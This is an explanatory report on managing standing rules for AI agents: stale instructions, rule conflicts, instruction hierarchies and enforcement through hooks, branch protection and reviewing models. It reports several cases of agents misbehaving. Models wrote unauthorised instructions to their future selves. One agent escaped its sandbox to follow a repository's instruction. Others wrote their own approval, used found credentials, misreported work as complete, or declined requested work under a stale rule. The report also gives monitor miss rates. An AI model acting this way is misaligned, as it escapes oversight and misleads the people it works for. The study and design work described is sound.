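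The repository also shows that a thorough search can find a lot of stale documentation. Over about six weeks, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures, and 48 of them were stale documentation, such as a wrong count of the available skills. But 35 of the 48 came from a single day with two full audits. Without those 35, stale documentation would account for 13 of 83 failures and would no longer be the largest category.

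Anthropic has developed a similar review for notes that the agent writes itself. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The company's remedy, called "dreaming", reorganises memory and corrects mistakes in it. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), the process runs while the system is idle and rereads the logs of past sessions. In one example, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had noted the wrong position for a building, which sent it in circles. Dreaming corrected the note by checking it against the log, and Claude then got past that part of the game.

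In the same game, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, accumulated 413 memory files, many of which soon went out of date, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges. The comparison doesn't show that keeping fewer notes caused the better result, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), also cautions that Anthropic's experiments used different models, data and scoring, so their results can't be used to rank memory methods.

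Dreaming should work well for a note that was wrong from the start, because the log contains the evidence. It can also catch a change in what the user wants, if the user has mentioned it in some session. It would probably have kept Illingworth's rule, since the log would have contained a clear instruction and a tool that followed it.

### Rules that a newer model may not need

Many rules start as corrections of one model's mistakes, and users keep them when they move to the next model. To test whether old fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in copies of the repository, each with and without its fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each version three times.

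| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
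| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | No result | No result |

Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the old failure didn't occur with or without the fix. Only one completed replay tested a written rule, the one about reversed decisions, so these results don't show that most old rules are obsolete. In the cover-letter task, the written ban on em-dashes stayed in both versions, so the replay tested only the automatic check. In the Git task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block.

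Three runs are also very few, since an agent that made a mistake half the time would still avoid it in all three one time in eight. The original failures involved other models, so the results can't show that an upgrade fixed anything. A reconstructed task may also lack whatever originally triggered the mistake.

The fifth task failed because the agent applied another rule, which was sound, to stale data. The rule told the agent to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The copied repository contained deadlines from an earlier date, and the agent compared them with the current date and declined the task in all six runs.

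An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt that task. It overestimated the time in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it. A replay can therefore show no difference either because the model no longer makes the mistake or because it still makes it despite the rule. In the first case the user can consider deleting the rule, and in the second the rule needs new wording or enforcement by code.

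### Ways to retire a rule

Recording the reason for a rule has the best evidence of the available remedies, though the evidence comes from small simulated tasks. The user can do it in one line when writing the rule. The consultant might note, "Added in March after the assistant chased Acme's finance chief over an invoice that Acme had already paid." If she later connects the assistant to her accounts so that it can see payments, she can tell that part of the reason no longer applies. She should keep the note where she will read it but the agent won't, as in Chakrabarti's experiment, because other experiments found that giving the model a reason sometimes lowers compliance.

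Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recommends recording which model version prompted a rule and setting a date to test it again. No study here measures whether review dates lead people to remove more stale rules. Events may be better triggers than dates, since changes such as renaming a branch or replacing a model happen on a particular day. Either trigger should prompt a question to the user, because if a rule expired automatically, its protection would end without anyone noticing.

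Replay tests suit frequent and harmless mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Rare mistakes require many more runs. If an agent without the rule would push to main in 1% of tasks, three trial runs would include no such push 97% of the time, and it would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Those runs would cost an affordable $35 or so at the same price, but the result would cover only the situation in the test. Testing a rule about client email would also require a simulated mailbox. If a rule guards against a serious and irreversible action, a replay without mistakes is weak grounds for deleting it, and one short line takes up little space. Chakrabarti likewise advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety-related instructions from automatic pruning.

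When a fact has changed, correcting the rule is usually better than deleting it. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that no agent went to the old location when the line was corrected, but when it was deleted, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs on one of the projects. On the project with the outdated test command, Sonnet 5.5 needed as many steps without the line as with the stale one. For example, if the team renames main to trunk, the rule should become "never push to trunk", and any hook that looks for the word "main" needs the same change.

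Rules disappear most often in mass rewrites, which are probably also the riskiest way to remove them. In Chakrabarti's data, rewrites had removed 60% of the rules that developers later restored. Limiting a file's length doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of rule text. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the size of AGENTS.md, rules moved into files that load on demand, and the total kept growing for several days. A later manual clean-up cut it by 32%, but it grew by another 27% within three weeks.

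Once a user decides that a rule has lapsed, archiving it is safer than erasing it. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing stale memories, points out that an outdated entry may still be valid as a record of the past. It also notes that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to a request and so be retrieved, which is why the archive has to be somewhere the agent doesn't search. An archived copy of "ask before emailing clients", with the date and the reason for dropping it, lets the consultant restore the exact wording if the assistant sends something it shouldn't.

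## What happens when a standing constraint conflicts with another rule or with today's request?

When a standing constraint conflicts with another instruction, the harness loads both but rarely determines which takes priority. The model usually has to choose, and different models choose differently. OpenAI publishes an order of priority for its models, but it doesn't make clear which instruction should win when a user's rule from months ago conflicts with what the same user wants today.

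Four kinds of conflict are worth separating, because each takes different information to resolve.

| Conflict | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules in one file | "Never push to main" and, 150 lines later, "push documentation fixes straight to main" | A note that the second rule is an exception to the first |
| Rules in different files | The team's file forbids pushing to main, and a developer's personal file says "push once the tests pass" | An order of precedence between the files |
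| Rules from different people | A manager wants to approve all client email, and the consultant tells her assistant to send routine messages | Knowing who has authority over client email |
| A standing rule and a new request | "Never push to main" and "get this live tonight" | Knowing what the user wants now |

### Contradictions in the files

Anthropic's documentation warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". Loading the files in a particular order doesn't fix this, because both rules stay in the text. McMillan found no detectable effect when a second file contradicted the rule being tested. A contradiction therefore doesn't always weaken a rule, but users can't rely on that.

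Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, a catalogue of common faults in instruction files. They collected advice from 14 online articles and grouped the practices to avoid into six "smells", a programmers' term for signs of a likely problem. They then looked for these smells in the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects, using a model to search for four of them. One researcher checked everything the model flagged. The table leaves out the false alarms, so two of its figures are lower than in the paper's abstract.

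| Smell | What it means | Files out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats style rules that a checking program already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its first version | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 16 |
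| Blind reference | Mentions another document without explaining its purpose | 14 |

In one contradictory file, one section required agents to put new components in one folder, and another section required a different folder. The model flagged 28 contradictions, of which 12 were false alarms. The true number is probably higher than the remaining 16, because the researcher checked only what the model had flagged, and the search covered one file at a time. Searching with a model is still an easy way to start.

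The paper's figures imply that 13 of the 16 contradictory files had 200 lines or more, so about 31% of the long files contained a contradiction, compared with 5% of the shorter ones. Some of that difference arises because a file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules that could clash. Doubling the number of rules therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs (39 rules make 741 pairs, and 78 make 3,003). This is a reason to prune a file even if its length alone does little harm.

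### Whose instruction counts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should rank instructions. Fixed rules in the Spec come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. The model should gather every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that it suspects are mistaken.

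OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

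According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's equivalent document relies on rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more of these conflicts to the model's judgment.

OpenAI's levels of authority separate the company that builds an application from the person who uses it, but they don't separate two colleagues. Claude Code's instruction files all arrive in one user message, so a model that applied OpenAI's ranking to them would give the employer's rules the same authority as a developer's latest request. The request would win because it came later, and any developer could then suspend a rule that protects the whole team.

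*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes permission to direct a task from permission to change or suspend the rules around it. A person may have the first without the second, and some changes may need someone else's approval. For example, a consultant may be free to decide what her assistant writes to a client but not to waive her manager's review. The model can apply this distinction only if the files identify who may grant exceptions.

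*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a different ranking, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, stored settings for each user, the user's current message, and data or tool output. Because stored settings outrank the current message, a model trained this way would follow a stored "never push to main" rule until the user changed the setting. This protects against hasty requests, but users have to change the setting for every exception. OpenAI's ranking lets users make exceptions easily, but they can also make them by accident.

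Neither ranking works well if the model is wrong about who wrote a rule. A line in a shared instruction file may come from the user, a colleague, an agent, or an outsider whose template somebody copied. These can all reach the model with the same label, because the label records how the text arrived, not who wrote it. A note that an agent wrote about its user may later look like the user's own instruction. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into compaction summaries. The models sometimes followed them after the context was replaced. The disclosure does not show that this happens in products people use, but it is a good reason to record where each stored rule came from.

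A model can also follow outsiders' text over a user's rule. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites a case from OpenAI in which a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed an instruction in a public repository to submit a pull request (a proposed change to a project), and spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Both rankings would have put the user's instruction first.

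### Whether models respect the order

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between instructions in the system prompt and the user's message. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user's message, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models favoured the system prompt more strongly.

Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user over the system prompt, but its internal activity indicated which instruction it would follow. The researchers raised the model's compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% by altering that activity. This part of the study tested one model on four conflicts, all about format, wording or style, so it's unclear whether rules about actions work the same way. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a similar failure with safety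 rules, in which a model gives a user's unsafe request more weight than the system prompt.

Models that grade other models' answers have the same bias. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), graders often preferred answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of simple examples in which the two frequently conflicted, most graders did significantly worse than random guessing. Training with such a grader could reward a model for ignoring the higher-priority instruction, although the benchmark did not test this.

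Most of this research measures what models write. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that even IHEval, an earlier test that includes tools, supplies the tool calls in advance instead of letting the model choose its actions. These results therefore don't show how often an agent would push to main against a rule in its system prompt, and they are even less informative about a rule in CLAUDE.md, which has the same privilege as the user's request. They do suggest that giving a rule more privilege doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

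### "Get this live tonight"

Suppose a developer writes "never push to main" in March and tells the agent in June to "get this live tonight". He may remember the rule and want an exception. He may have forgotten it, and would be upset if the agent skipped review. Or he may expect the agent to follow the rule by opening a pull request, getting a colleague's approval and using the team's normal release process.

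The agent should first look for a way to satisfy both instructions. Under the 2025 Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant, and "get this live" does none of these if a colleague can review the change. But the agent shouldn't satisfy the rule only on a technicality. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec adds a warning against getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. If the rule exists to ensure review, asking a second agent to push the change would break the rule.

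If nobody is available to review the change, the two instructions conflict, and there is a good case for following the newer one. The developer knows what is happening tonight, perhaps that customers can't log in, and the person who wrote the rule did not. Old rules also tend to stay in files after they stop being useful. DC-Bench showed that agents can do well when a new rule plainly replaces an old one, but a request that only implies an exception is much weaker evidence of what the user wants. If the agent wrongly assumes an exception, unreviewed code goes live late at night. Restoring the earlier version with Git won't recall emails that faulty code has already sent or refund payments it has processed.

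Holding to the rule makes sense because a ban on pushing to main matters most under time pressure, when people are tempted to skip the review. Urgency is therefore poor evidence that the developer wants an exception. The rule is also more specific than the request, and in law, a later general statute does not normally repeal an earlier specific one. If the agent wrongly holds to the rule, an urgent repair waits until morning. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agent made a similar error when it applied a sound rule to old deadlines and declined the work its user had requested.

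The rule's age doesn't help much to resolve the conflict. The 2025 Spec recommends assuming that earlier context still applies when that is plausible, and treats the time between messages as one cue. But unless the file includes dates, the rule and the request may appear a few lines apart in the model's context, with nothing to show that the rule is three months older.

Asking costs little compared with either mistake. Let p be the probability that the developer wants an exception, B the cost of an unwanted push, D the cost of an unwanted delay, and Q the cost of a question. The expected costs are then:

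- pushing: (1 − p) × B
- holding to the rule: p × D
- asking: Q

With invented penalties of 100 for an unwanted push, 20 for an unwanted delay and 1 for a question, asking has the lowest expected penalty whenever p, the probability that the developer wants the push, is between 5% and 99%. Guessing does better only when the agent is almost certain what the developer wants. For a rule about punctuation, where either mistake is no worse than the question, the agent should choose without asking.

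The calculation assumes that the developer answers promptly. If the agent asks at midnight and he replies at eight, the question causes the delay it was supposed to avoid. The agent should ask when it receives the task, while he is still at his desk. If it discovers the conflict later, it can prepare the pull request, run the tests and leave only the push for him to approve. If the agent asks too often, he may start approving requests without reading them, or tell it to stop asking, and it could save that instruction as an overly broad note.

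The revised Spec also favours asking in cases like this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. A one-off request shouldn't become a lasting preference, so permission to push tonight wouldn't cover a push next week. Inferred preferences should never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, so approving several emails in a row wouldn't cancel a rule to ask first.

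Ask-first rules are easier to reconcile with new requests because they already include a way to get permission. If the consultant tells her assistant to "get the quotes out by five", it can prepare them and ask for her approval, as long as it leaves her enough time to reply. A request to "email Dana the revised quote" is less clear because it may itself be the approval. The assistant can send the quote if the consultant wrote the rule to control who receives email, but it should show her the draft if she wrote the rule to check the wording.

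Users can avoid much of this guesswork by writing down how exceptions work: "Never push to main. An urgent request is not permission to skip review. If there is no other way, ask me, and treat my answer as covering that push only." They can also state an exception in the request itself, such as "push this straight to main, just this once". Nobody seems to have tested how reliably agents follow written exception clauses.

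### Four agents and one clash

Dhuri accidentally observed a conflict between a standing rule and a series of tasks. The trial used a 278-word rules file that included a rule about *idempotency keys*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. If a payment request times out and the customer's program sends it again, the server might charge the customer twice. But if both requests carry the same unique key, the server can recognise the second as a repeat and ignore it.

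The file required a key for any operation that could be retried, such as a payment. It also required agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more. These two rules conflicted on many tasks, which described a retryable operation without mentioning a key. A third rule required agents to resolve ambiguity by choosing the strictest reading consistent with the task, without inventing extra requirements.

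Claude Code worked on 20 small web applications, and the other three agents on about 12 each. Each application had a three-step task. Dhuri wrote hidden tests for each task, then ran the agents with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of similar length. The table shows the average share of hidden tests the finished work passed.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
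| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, followed the rule about keys, while the other three followed the task. Its programs required a key even for operations such as issuing an access credential. The hidden tests never sent one, so the programs failed them. Codex's score fell in 6 of its 12 applications, and its messages mentioned the added requirement in all six. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete when the tests it had written passed but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

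Dhuri describes Codex's reading as defensible, and the low score doesn't mean that Codex made the wrong choice. The result shows that different agents can build different software from the same file. A narrower scope would have removed much of the conflict, because the four applications where Codex did worst didn't handle payments.

Codex never asked for a decision in its 108 steps in the main part of the trial. Across all four agents, the agents asked in 1 of 168 steps with the rules file, 5 of 171 with no file and 9 of 165 with the neutral file. They were working unattended, and the rules file told them how to resolve ambiguity, so they may ask more often in normal use. Each agent did each task only once in the main comparison, so it's unclear how often Codex would make the same choice. Across matched pairs, the rules file lowered the average score by 7.7 points, or by 1.3 points with Codex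 excluded.

The second part of the trial tested whether agents would cross a forbidden boundary. Three of the agents met four temptations:

- a disused route around a service that had refused their request
- a destructive administrative command
- a malicious instruction planted in material they had to read
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

For the first three, Dhuri placed a filter called a gate between the agent and a simulated service to block and log forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated runs, 3 without a file and 2 with the rules file. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all.

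A mistake in Dhuri's script prevented the most important comparison. Agents with no file and agents with the rules file were meant to run both with and without the gate, but for these three boundaries the script ran them only with it. We therefore can't tell from the trial how often either group would have crossed a boundary without the gate. Only agents with the neutral file ran without it, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Comparing that figure with the 5 attempts in 90 runs would be misleading, partly because the gate identified itself when it refused a request, which may have changed what agents did next.

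Dhuri registered nine predictions before the trial, and only one received even partial support. It concerned the small cost of giving Claude Code a file, which was about the same whether or not the file contained rules. Three results were inconclusive, including whether the rules file reduced bugs, because no agent produced any bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for. The four predictions about boundaries received no verdict because each condition had only 15 runs and the registered plan required at least 20 observations. Dhuri did not test the remaining prediction because it depended on an earlier one succeeding.

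One unregistered comparison hints that a written rule can restrain an agent. In all five runs of the destructive-command tests without a rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with a rules file that banned credentials the agent had not been given for the task, no found token reached the service. But in one of those runs, OpenCode tried to use an administrator's token from a backup file, and only the gate stopped it.

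## Which constraints can be turned into checks that bind the agent?

Code can enforce a constraint if it can recognise the relevant action before it happens. It can enforce "Never push to main" almost completely, but "Ask before emailing clients" only partly, because it can't always tell who is a client. Rules about tone or good sense mostly have to stay as text.

### What 99% compliance means over 200 occasions

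Suppose an agent follows a rule on 99% of the occasions when it applies, a higher rate than most that researchers have measured. If the occasions are independent, the chance that the agent breaks the rule at least once in 200 occasions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Getting that chance below 5% would take a compliance rate of about 99.97%.

If an agent breaks a style rule twice in 200 occasions, the result is a few minutes of tidying, but a single breach of a rule against deleting a client's records may do all the harm the rule was meant to prevent, however often the agent has otherwise followed it.

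Real breaches are probably not independent. Voria and colleagues found that agents tended to follow a given coding rule either always or never, so an agent's breaches may all come from one kind of task that a particular user never assigns. But users can't know this in advance, so for actions they can't undo, it makes sense to look for a check that doesn't depend on the model.

### Four places for "never push to main"

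| Where the rule is | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A line in an instruction file | Nothing by itself, though the agent may follow it | One line of context, which the harness must restore after compaction |
| A permission setting | Commands that match a pattern | Refusals or questions about harmless pushes that match the same pattern |
| A hook | Commands that a script identifies as pushes to main | Writing, testing and installing the script |
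| Branch protection on the server | Direct pushes to main from anyone the setting covers | Administrator access, and delays to urgent repairs |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A more specific rule doesn't take priority, so a developer who denies every `git push` can't make an exception for certain branches. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a milder setting that asks the user before every `git push`, but this interrupts the agent even when it pushes to its own branch.

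The order in which permission rules apply differs between products. In agent settings from Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, allow rules come before ask rules. A rule to ask before pushing therefore has no effect if a broader rule already allows the command. A developer who copies permission rules from one product to another should check that the agent still asks.

A hook can be more precise than a pattern, which only compares text. For example, a push command doesn't always name the branch it will change, but a hook can look this up. A hook can also approve commands, but Anthropic states that deny and ask rules still apply to the commands it approves. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook and the gate in Dhuri's trial likewise inspected actions before allowing them.

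Branch protection is a setting on the server that hosts the team's shared repository, such as GitHub. The server rejects direct pushes to main, whichever harness, script or person sent them, and accepts changes only through a pull request, which can require a colleague's approval. The setting should cover administrators too, because an agent usually acts with its user's credentials. The drawback is that an urgent fix at midnight has to wait for a reviewer unless the team has agreed on an emergency procedure.

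The written rule is still useful alongside these checks because it lets the agent plan to open a pull request from the start. The wording of the refusal message also affects whether the agent then complies. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that enforces rules in the operating system and tested it on 190 short recordings of coding work. When the system explained which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when the system only refused.

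The same experiment shows how checks can miss different actions with the same effect. Three systems that examined only the agent's requests to use tools detected 34% to 40% of violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers designed two-thirds of the violations to happen indirectly. On direct violations, the systems performed about equally well. A check generally covers more routes to the same result when it is close to what it protects, which is a good reason to use branch protection.

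### Deciding who counts as a client

An early design for rules of this kind includes a close parallel to "ask before emailing clients". Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. In their example, an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the harness asks the user to confirm. The consultant's rule would have the same structure:

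- Trigger: the assistant is about to send an email.
- Condition: the recipient is a client.
- Enforcement: hold the email until the consultant approves it.

If a rule requires approval for emails to clients, a harness that controls the email tool can handle everything except identifying which recipients are clients. A list of clients is precise, but somebody has to maintain it, and the first email to a new client will go out without approval if nobody has added them yet.

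It is safer to list the people the assistant may email freely, and have it ask about everyone else, than to list the clients it must ask about. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) explain the principle in *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's actions. A missing fact blocks an action if the rule requires that fact before allowing the action, but lets the action through if the rule requires the fact before blocking it. For the consultant, an incomplete list of colleagues leads to an unnecessary question, while an incomplete list of clients leads to an unapproved email.

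Suppose the assistant sends 40 emails a day: 25 to colleagues, 10 to clients and 5 to other people. Asking about every email would interrupt the consultant 40 times. Asking about everyone except listed colleagues would interrupt her 15 times, five more than with a perfect list of clients. A model could reduce the interruptions by judging the five doubtful recipients, but then the rule would partly depend on a model again.

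The harness must also check that the approval came from the user. In the inbox experiment described earlier, one agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. The gate in NOMOS prevents this by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Each approval covers one attempt, so if an approved action fails, the agent must ask again before retrying.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their system on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that involved unsafe actions. Without the system, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and the system prevented the unsafe action in 78 of them. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The unsafe actions it missed included harmful messages and changes inside online services, which it could not observe from the agent's computer. A check on client email therefore belongs in the tool or service that sends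 the email.

### Converting a whole instruction file

Most written rules leave out something a check would need. Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects. Models labeled the rules, and people reviewed a sample.

| What a check would have to examine | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or way of communicating | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
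| A single action, such as one command | 29% |
| Several actions, such as running tests before saving changes | 16% |

In principle, code could detect a breach of any rule outside the first row. But only 26.4% of those rules, or about 22% of all the rules, named every command, file or pattern that a check would need. For example, "Never push to main directly" did, but "Do not update dependencies without approval" did not, because a check would also depend on what the user had approved in that session.

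In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested how far a program could fill these gaps. ContextCov reads each rule with the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" in a section on backend testing isn't applied to the whole project. One model rewrites the rule as a complete sentence and selects the kind of check it needs. Another model writes the check, which may intercept a command, inspect new code or trace dependencies between parts of a program.

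Sharma gave an agent 300 programming tasks from 12 projects under three conditions. In two of the conditions, the agent received feedback and had up to five rounds to correct its work.

| What the agent received | Finished work with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| The file and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| The file and ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

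The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% probably overstates the benefit, because the same checks supplied the feedback and scored the results. The agent given only the file also had no chance to correct its work. A model wrote the instruction files from each project's existing documentation and settings. People examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. The 88.3% measures how often the agent satisfied the checks, which is not quite the same as how often it did what the projects' developers wanted.

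ContextCov could not turn every rule into a firm check. Of its 788 checks, 93 covered design principles, such as a ban on one component using another's stored settings. These required a model's judgement, so they only produced warnings. Sharma left out rules too vague to test, because enforcing them would require more information from whoever wrote them. The system interpreted ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" blocks three similar programs everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder.

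*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, takes the policy that any window open more than 20% must be closed when the air conditioning is turned on and converts it into an executable obligation. With the windows at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the system works out that it must close the first two. Applying this rule takes no guesswork, but few people write rules for their assistants this precisely.

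### When a check blocks the wrong thing

A faulty check can do more damage than a faulty line of text, because the agent can't ignore the check when it is obviously wrong. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from customer-service policies for an airline and a shop. Automatic tests showed that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. One policy required the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the customer was authenticated.

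Other rules can run but do the opposite of what their author meant. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old sessions against the new rule, which would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in sessions where the agent had completed its task. The consultant could similarly test a new email rule against last month's sent mail before she switches it on.

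After these repairs, the share of record-changing actions that were violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent also completed its tasks more consistently. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar benefit from hand-written checks. Its explanation is that blocking a forbidden change can prevent an error that would have made the task impossible to complete.

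However, stricter checks can also keep the agent from completing harmless tasks. In a test of NOMOS with simulated workplace chat, 15 of 105 attacks had been getting through. One repair stopped all 15, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Wang and colleagues report a smaller drop for AgentSpec. Its rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task, while the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. But they wrote those rules knowing which hazards the test contained. Rules written by a model missed about 29% of the hazards.

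### Approvals that people stop reading

An ask-first check also depends on the user reading the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

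More worryingly, only 13.6% of testers in an experiment in the August article refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic hired the 1,053 paid testers through a research firm, and each saw such a command in one permission prompt during a coding session. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who are.

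Fatigue can also lead people to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed them altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a model that reviews the agent's riskier actions. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August. Its standard rules block pushes to main but allow pushes to the branch the agent is working on. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In tests Anthropic reported in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

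To combine these rates with the earlier arithmetic, suppose again that an agent follows a rule 99% of the time over 200 occasions, and that a reviewer catches some of the breaches.

| Reviewer | Share of breaches caught | Chance of at least one uncaught breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87% |
| A person like the paid testers | 13.6% | 82% |
| Auto mode, at the rate in the March tests | 83% | 29% |
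| Auto mode, at the rate in the experiment | 89% | 20% |

The table's figures depend on the reviewer's errors being independent of the agent's. They also apply rates for plainly dangerous commands to rules in general, though an email to a client looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the consultant's rule. The rates all come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Even if these figures are right, a 20% chance is too high for something that must never happen, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

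For ask-first rules, these results suggest asking fewer questions that each cover more. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though not necessarily more carefully, since a plan gives them more to disagree with. The consultant's assistant could show her all five drafts at four o'clock, with the recipients at the top, instead of interrupting her five times during the day. Nobody seems to have tested this with email.

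### Sorting rules between text and checks

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, separates how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a system enforces it. A fuzzy aim, such as avoiding flattery, can only have soft enforcement by a model. The avoidable mistake is to have a precise rule and merely ask the model to follow it, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Adding the cost of a breach gives a procedure that a user can apply to each rule:

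1. Ask what one breach would cost and whether anyone could undo it. If the harm is small and easy to repair, leave the rule as text, or use an existing checking program if there is one.
2. If the harm is serious, ask whether code could recognise the action from the command, the recipient or the amount. If so, put a check as close as possible to the place where the harm would happen.
3. If part of the rule needs judgement, have the code stop a wider set of actions that it can recognise, and let a person decide within that set. If this would produce too many questions, take away the agent's ability to perform the action and let it only prepare the work.

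| Rule | Can the harm be undone? | Is the trigger precise? | What needs judgement? | Where to put the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never push to main" | Partly. Git can restore the code, but not undo what faulty code has done | Yes | Very little | Branch protection, with a hook to explain the refusal |
| "Never spend more than £200 without asking me" | Sometimes, through a refund | Yes, once the user says whether the limit is per purchase or per month | Very little | A limit on the payment card, and an ask rule in the payment tool |
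| "Ask before emailing clients" | No | Yes for sending, no for "clients" | Who counts as a client | Approval for everyone except listed colleagues, or access that lets the assistant only write drafts |
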